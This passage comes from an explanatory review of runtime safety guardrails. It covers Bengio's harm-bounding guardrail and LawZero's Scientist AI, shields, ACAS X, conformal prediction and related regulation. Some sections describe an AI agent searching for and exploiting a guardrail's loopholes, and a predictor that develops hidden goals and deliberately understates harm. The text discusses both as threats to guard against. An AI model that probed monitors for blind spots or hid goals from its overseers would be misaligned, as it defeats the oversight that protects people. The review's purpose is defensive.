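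The experiment therefore supports the theorem, but it gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a plain average at settings where an agent can get anything done. The game is a hard test of caution because it ties reward to danger. An agent that books meetings, by contrast, has many useful actions that are harmless under every plausible theory.

### Theories of a larger world

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first of their open problems. The problem could be much worse in a world more complicated than one with ten features. Suppose a theory's prior halves with every bit needed to write it down, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. The true theory's prior is then about $10^{-301}$, and 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. A false theory that takes only 100 bits would stay on the list until the data had reduced its posterior by a factor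 of about $10^{272}$.

If two theories differ only about the result of an action nobody has tried, the data can't change their relative plausibility, so a false theory that predicts harm could block the action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. A demonstration would provide the missing evidence without letting the agent experiment, but someone would have to demonstrate each new kind of action.

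This caution does help against an agent that tampers with the records. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data from that period can't separate them. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to stay on the list. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before there is any example to learn from.

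Engineers must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues would start from instructions in ordinary language and keep a distribution over their possible meanings. If someone tells an agent not to delete anything important, the guardrail would use the strictest plausible meaning of "important". This protects against a convenient misreading but adds to the guardrail's overcaution.

A complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations instead, much as a person considering a risky decision imagines a few ways it could go wrong. They have not yet proved such a bound.

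### Moving the computation into training

The game has so few theories that a computer can update all 1,024 posteriors exactly at every step. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference, in which a neural network learns to produce approximate posteriors. Unlike mean-field variational inference, which fits a new approximation to each dataset, the network trains on many datasets and can then give an answer for a new one in one forward pass, or a few if it builds a theory step by step.

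One way to train such a network uses the fact that a computer can calculate the prior times the likelihood for any single theory, even when it can't add up the total over all theories. The network $q$ proposes a theory $\tau$, and training reduces the squared error

$$\Big(\log Z + \log q(\tau \mid D) - \log\big[P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is an estimate of the unknown total, which the computer learns at the same time. If the error is zero for every theory, $q(\tau \mid D)$ is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it is the exact posterior. Researchers have used amortised methods to infer causal structures and to sample from difficult posteriors in language models, which Bengio and colleagues take as evidence that the approach is feasible.

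The bound depends on theories that samples rarely include, so fast sampling solves only part of the problem. Finding a theory with a posterior of 0.00005 takes about 60,000 random draws for 95% confidence. At 4 milliseconds per draw, the rate of the small image classifier in the adaptive sampling test, this takes four minutes for each proposed action. That delay could be acceptable before an agent deletes a folder, but not while a car is driving. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest sampling at a low temperature, which concentrates the draws on the theories that matter to the search. They acknowledge that approximating the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

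Small errors in the posterior also affect the guardrail more than they affect an average. If the network assigns a theory a posterior of 0 when the correct value is 0.0001, the posterior average changes by at most 0.0001. But 0.0001 is twice the $\alpha$ used in the game, so the guardrail would wrongly drop the theory, which might be the true one. The proof assumes exact posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for approximation error.

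### An agent that searches for mistakes

An agent under pressure to complete a task may find the guardrail's mistakes faster than it would by chance. Suppose the guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous variants of a plan and the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. An agent that trains against the guardrail could do better by learning which kinds of action the guardrail misjudges.

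The theorem covers this search if the posteriors are exact, because the bound applies to every action at once. It doesn't cover errors in a neural network's estimates. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they note that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Approximate Bayesian neural networks are vulnerable too.

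A stronger guardrail may leave fewer loopholes but needs more computation. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Yoshua Bengio considers it important that a guardrail AI be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If the guardrail must then be about as large as the agent, each check could take about as much computation as the agent's own decision, and repeated sampling would add more.

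### From Guaranteed Safe AI to Scientist AI

The guardrail belongs to a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and others, including Bengio, proposed in 2024. The programme would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee by combining a world model, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks actions against both. In the guardrail, the posterior over theories is the world model and the harm bound is the verifier. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether the full programme is feasible.

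In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop a system called Scientist AI. The immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety.

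The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish between "someone claimed X" and "X is true", so that it can learn from what people write without treating every claim as fact. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations $z$ that bear on a question $X$. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system averages over them:

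$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

The Explainer is a form of amortised inference, because it learns in advance which explanations are worth considering.

The new guardrail compares two predictions of harm $H$, one for releasing an answer and one for withholding it. It uses log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{release}) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge c.$$

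With $c = 1$ and a 0.1% risk from withholding, the guardrail blocks an answer that would raise the risk to about 0.27% or more. If the risk from withholding is already 1%, it allows answers that would raise the risk to as much as about 2.7%. The same threshold therefore permits a larger absolute increase in situations that are already dangerous.

This rule averages probabilities over the posterior, as the second guardrail in the game did, instead of using the worst plausible theory. That makes it much easier to compute, but the 2024 bound no longer applies. Many small permitted risks can also add up, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave to future work how the limit for one answer relates to the risk of a whole deployment.

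Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that the Predictor itself might develop hidden goals and deliberately underestimate harm. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so they argue that it has no reason to favour dangerous networks. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training loss before training begins, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

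$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R.$$

If $R$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 10, the probability is at most one in 100,000. But nobody can compute either number in practice. Experiments could show that a claimed value of $R$ is too low, but they could not confirm that value on their own. The inequality follows almost immediately from the two definitions, so the case depends on informal arguments that both numbers are small.

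Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also exclude several problems in the earlier paper from the theorem: mistakes caused by too little data or computation, adversarial queries, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. A Predictor with no hidden goals could still miss a danger, or approve an action that an agent had designed to deceive it.

### What anyone has measured

LawZero has yet to publish a test of Scientist AI blocking an agent's actions. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a formal safety argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The experimental study on LawZero's research page tests whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations. More work may follow, since BetaKit reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the two governments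 have committed C$300 million.

Developers currently monitor deployed agents mostly with trained classifiers and other language models that review the agents' actions. They also restrict agents' permissions and require human approval for some steps. None of these methods provides a proven bound on harm.

An outside study, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), tested whether current language models already have one property that Scientist AI needs. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it from possible explanations. The two results should agree, because otherwise a guardrail could allow or block the same action depending on how the software phrases the question.

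The average gap in log-odds ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. All the models did well on questions that supplied every number and required only a calculation. The gaps were larger when the evidence was in words or when the event required several claims to all be true. On questions with both features, Haiku's average gap was 0.80.

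Averaging a model's answers across different wordings would reduce only some of these errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would reduce them. Gemini's varied about as much, but often around values other than zero, so averaging would still leave a gap. Models that wrote longer reasoning before answering were not more consistent.

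A large gap could still serve as a warning, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. With two possible explanations, measuring the gap takes five separate calls to the model, which is modest for an agent that acts every few minutes.

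These results come from only 95 questions, and Potash chose questions whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. A guardrail has to distinguish a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.01, but the study could not test this because it treated any answer below 0.01 as 0.01.

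## How can offline analysis support a fast runtime check?

A guardrail that searches for rare but plausible theories could take minutes to judge one action. Engineers can avoid such delays by doing the slow reasoning before release and leaving only a small calculation for runtime. They might prepare a proof about a region of inputs, a table of the best actions, a threshold, or a network that imitates a slower one.

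### Shields that switch off where a proof exists

A shield is a program that checks every action a controller proposes and replaces any that would break a written safety rule. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested shields on controllers that had learned by trial and error to avoid obstacles in a simulated two-dimensional world. The five best controllers had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each one behave unsafely. Both results can hold because 100 trials without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 3%.

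A shield prevented every collision, but the controllers needed 31 to 40 times as much computing time with it. Most of that time was unnecessary, because the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore worked out in advance where the shield wasn't needed. A sampling program split the input space into regions that looked safe and regions with a known failure. A formal verifier then tried to prove that the apparently safe regions were safe, which took about two hours per controller on a computing cluster. Another program merged the remaining regions, typically about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones to make it faster to check whether an input fell inside one. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs when it isn't needed, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee.

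When the shield ran only in the merged regions, the controllers needed 13 to 22 times as much computing time as they did without a shield. On a robot navigation task, the method cut this multiple from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6, but for that task the researchers used sampling instead of a formal proof.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions use models far too large for a verifier to analyze. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) addresses this problem with FEARL, a system that divides the robot's software in two. A large controller interprets the camera image and the instruction and outputs 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units uses these numbers and readings from a few safety sensors to choose the action. The offline analysis covers only the small network, but it does so for every possible output of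 the controller, so the robot should not drive into a wall even if the controller misreads the scene completely.

The table gives simulation results. A violation is a collision or a crossed boundary, and an override is an action that the shield replaced.

| Task | Inputs certified | Offline time | Actions overridden | Violations, without and with shield | Success, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
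| Simple playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0.09% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 0.12% | 1.3% and 0% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 1.13% | 2.7% and 0% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 0.74% | 1.6% and 0% | 89.6% and 87.2% |

The low override rates are encouraging, but the shield lowered the off-the-shelf controller's success rate by 12 percentage points while changing only about one action in 90. The paper times only the offline work, so it doesn't show how fast the runtime check is.

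FEARL's certificate is probabilistic because it comes from sampling. The researchers aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That 0.5% is a share of the region's volume, and a robot doesn't visit all parts of the region equally often. The bound on the violation rate is therefore

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu,$$

where $\rho$ is 0.005, $\mu$ is the certified share of all inputs, and $\bar d$ is the robot's highest density of visits, with 1 meaning that it visits everything equally. If the indoor robot's inputs fall evenly within 1% of the total volume, $\bar d$ is 100 and the bound is 39%. The absence of violations in simulation is better evidence of safety than this bound.

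A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. Eighteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 15%. The certificate for this robot was weaker, because the analysis sampled 100 points at a time instead of 3,500. If 0.5% of a region is unsafe, 100 random points will all miss the unsafe part about 61% of the time.

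The method depends entirely on the safety sensors. The physical robot measured distances with a laser scanner, which the software reduced to 11 directions, 18 degrees apart. At a distance of 20 centimetres, a table leg thinner than about 6 centimetres could stand undetected between two of them. If a direction returned no valid reading, the software treated the path as clear for 3 metres, which is dangerous near glass or a dark surface that returns no signal. The method also covers only hazards that such sensors can detect. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't enforce a rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table.

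### Decisions looked up in flight

Engineers can work out the best action for every situation and store the results, instead of checking a controller's actions. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, works this way. It advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold course when another aircraft comes too close.

The developers describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are closest. They also specify how likely each next state is after each piece of advice, and how costly a collision or an unnecessary alert would be. A computer on the ground then works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the expected cost of every action $a$ in every state $s$:

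$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ is the next state. The aircraft carries the resulting table. In flight, its sensors give a probability $b(s)$ for each state the encounter might be in, and about once a second the computer chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. If moving towards it has a penalty of 100 and moving away has a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 71.5 for climbing and 33.5 for descending, so the advice is to descend.

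This is the same expected-loss rule used to decide that the car should brake, so ACAS X makes a Bayesian decision in real time. It can do so because its uncertainty concerns a few physical quantities instead of millions of network weights, and because the losses that take long to compute are already in the table.

The table is optimal only for the developers' model of an encounter, and only to the precision of its grid. The advice can be wrong if a pilot responds later than the model assumes or an intruder manoeuvres unexpectedly. The calculation also assumes that all doubt about the current state will vanish at the next step, so it never recommends an action just to reduce that doubt. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues compared a development version with a formal proof of which advice was safe, and found cases where they conflicted.

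Size also limits tables, because each added quantity multiplies the number of entries. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues replaced a table with a neural network that needed about a thousandth of the storage. But a network only approximates the table, so engineers have to verify it again. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks designed for unmanned aircraft, proving several safety properties and finding an input that violated another. A camera image has far too many possible values for a table, so tables suit the decision that follows perception better than perception itself.

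### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, turns any classifier's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the split version, engineers hold back $n$ labelled examples from training and compute a score for each, such as

$$s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. To be wrong at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, they sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold $\hat q$. At runtime, the set contains every class whose score is no higher:

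$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - \hat p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

For example, with 19 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. If the classifier gives a new image probabilities of 0.45 for a cyclist, 0.35 for a pedestrian and 0.20 for a post, the scores are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. Only the first two are below 0.70, so the set is "cyclist or pedestrian". Comparing three numbers with a threshold takes almost no time.

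The guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and 18 of those places (90%) are at or below the threshold. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so the guarantee holds equally for a single network and for the average over a poor approximate posterior. The only benefit of a better posterior is that it may give smaller sets.

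The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. The true rate for one particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about 6 percentage points with 19 calibration examples, and by about 1 point with 999.

The coverage target is also an average over all kinds of image. A system that is right 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at night still meets a 90% target if a tenth of its images are taken at night. For a car, even an error rate of 0.001 could be dangerous. If fewer than one image in a thousand shows a pedestrian, the prediction sets could leave out every pedestrian and still meet the target. Engineers can fix this by calibrating on pedestrian images alone, but a rate of 0.001 then requires at least 999 such images, all from separate scenes.

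Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. If fog raises the scores so that only 60% of them fall at or below 0.70, the sets contain the right answer only 60% of the time. Engineers can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration examples, but only if they know how much more common each kind of input has become. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the error target after every prediction:

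$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each miss makes the following sets larger. This keeps the long-run error rate on target even under shift, but the system has to learn the right answer soon after each prediction. A weather forecaster does, while a car may never find out what it failed to see.

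### One network that imitates many

Distillation trains a small or ordinary network, the student, to reproduce the output of a slower teacher. In 2015 Anoop Korattikara and colleagues used it to compress samples from a Bayesian posterior into one network. Offline, the computer runs all the posterior samples or ensemble members on a large set of inputs and averages their predictions into $\bar p(y \mid x)$. It then trains the student's prediction $q(y \mid x)$ to minimise

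$$-\sum_y \bar p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x).$$

At runtime only the student runs, so each estimate takes one forward pass.

A student model that copies only an ensemble's average prediction doesn't learn how much the members disagree. In 2019 Andrey Malinin and colleagues instead trained the student to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the members' separate predictions. Unlike an evidential network, this student can learn the distribution's spread from the ensemble's actual disagreement.

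Inputs on which the ensemble disagrees are hard to find. Its members usually agree about the training images because they all learned the same labels, so engineers need to distil on distorted or additional images, which don't need labels. The student still may not copy the ensemble on an input unlike any of these images, such as an overturned truck, and even a perfect copy would repeat the ensemble's mistakes.

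### Combining old evidence with live signals

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, also questions offline tests, because producing inputs that represent everything a deployed system might receive is as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly. They propose using live inputs as the test cases. These inputs have no labels, so a monitor needs some indirect sign of whether the system's answers are right.

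Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, combine two kinds of evidence. Offline, engineers measure the network's accuracy on familiar and on shifted data, along with the error rates of a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In operation, they count how often the detector raises an alarm. If $t$ is the share of recent inputs it flags, $\mathrm{TPR}$ is the share of shifted inputs it catches, and $\mathrm{TNR}$ is the share of familiar inputs it correctly passes, the true share of shifted inputs is about

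$$p = \frac{t - (1-\mathrm{TNR})}{\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1}.$$

For wildlife photographs, the network was right on 91% of images from familiar cameras and 31% of images from unfamiliar ones. Suppose the detector has a TPR and TNR of 0.9 and flags 26% of recent images. Then $p$, the share of recent images from unfamiliar cameras, is 0.2, and the estimated accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.91 + 0.2 \times 0.31$, or 79%.

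In simulated deployments on five datasets, the estimates were typically within 0.1 of the true accuracy. They were far better than the ordinary test score when shift was common, but usually no better when it was rare. The main weakness is that the method assumes all shifted data are equally difficult. A network that outlines polyps in bowel images succeeded on 71% and 74% of images in two unfamiliar collections but only 33% in a third. If engineers had used the 74% figure and a hospital's images resembled the third collection, the estimate would have been 41 percentage points too high.

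The researchers also attached illustrative costs to each outcome, including $6,735 for a missed polyp. Without the detector, once about 40% of the images were shifted, the system cost more than having a doctor check every image. When the detector passed suspicious images to a doctor, the system didn't reach that cost until about 90% were shifted. A hospital can use this calculation to decide when to take a system out of service. Because it describes an average over many recent inputs, and the researchers didn't consider execution time, a car can't use it to decide whether to brake for the current image.

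In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis and Operational Design Domain*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use information about the surroundings instead. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system should work, such as limits on speed, rain and darkness. For a car that parks itself, they start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that could cause it. They turn the result into a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each one, not a neural network.

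Experts fill in the probability tables before release, and simulations can refine them. In operation, the car uses Bayes' rule to calculate a confidence score from these tables and the current weather, light and speed. Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout can also be an input, so an approximate posterior can contribute to a decision without being its only basis. The diagram has few variables, so the calculation takes little compute, but the score can't account for conditions left out of the diagram.

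The researchers connected the model to a car in the CARLA simulator but didn't test whether its scores predicted detection errors. Some of the limits they derived from simulation also conflict. Under the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule places any speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another places speeds above 57 km/h inside it if rainfall is below a set level. Engineers can find such a conflict more easily in a short list of written rules than in a neural network.

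### Proofs within a tenth of a second

Some formal reasoning is fast enough to run during operation. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) work with barrier functions, which prove that a controlled system stays safe. A barrier function $B$ assigns a number to every state. $B$ must be at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones, and the system's motion must never take $B$ from one side of zero to the other. If these conditions hold, the system can't reach an unsafe state.

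When the barrier function is a neural network, proving these conditions everywhere can take too long. In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, an offline verifier took 50 seconds on a network with two layers of eight units, but had not finished after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 units.

Henzinger and colleagues check only the part of the state space that the satellite could soon reach. A program uses the satellite's current position and thrust limits to compute a region that must contain its path over the next few seconds. If the region touches an unsafe state, the program checks the barrier's conditions where the region crosses $B = 0$. A ReLU network is linear within each piece of that boundary, so each check needs only a set of linear inequalities. If a check fails, the satellite can switch to a backup controller.

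The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it checked 20 seconds ahead, and the satellite's control interval was 100 milliseconds. For the network that the offline verifier could not verify, the monitor raised warnings in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty barrier function can therefore still be valid along many paths.

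The researchers prove that the monitor warns in time if three conditions hold: the predicted region contains the path, the verifier is correct, and every check finishes within the control interval. Their timings are averages, so they don't establish the last condition. Checks may take longest near the edge of the safe region, where the satellite has the least time to react. The satellite also has only six state variables and well-understood physics, whereas nobody has equally reliable equations of motion for a car among pedestrians.

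### What the rules require

Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that safety certification has traditionally required a complete and correct specification before operation, which engineers can't write for a system that works in an open environment. Newer rules therefore call for monitoring as well as testing.

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It recommends that developers define the operational domain, check during operation whether inputs stay inside it and outputs stay within their performance limits, and pass that information to users. Quantified uncertainty is one way to indicate how reliable an output is. The paper's guidance is not legally binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this work into detailed specifications.

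The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements the existing road-vehicle standards on faults and performance limits with requirements for AI components. To comply, manufacturers must argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and must plan for monitoring after release. They can choose which techniques to use. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

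Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. They can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article doesn't require an uncertainty estimate with each output. Other articles cover monitoring and require human oversight, automatic logs and a plan for tracking performance after sale.

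*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have their own safety legislation, but future rules under that legislation must take the Act's requirements into account.

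None of these texts calls for Bayesian methods. A developer could meet a monitoring requirement with an approximate posterior, a shield or a conformal threshold, but would need evidence that the chosen check works in the conditions where the system will operate.
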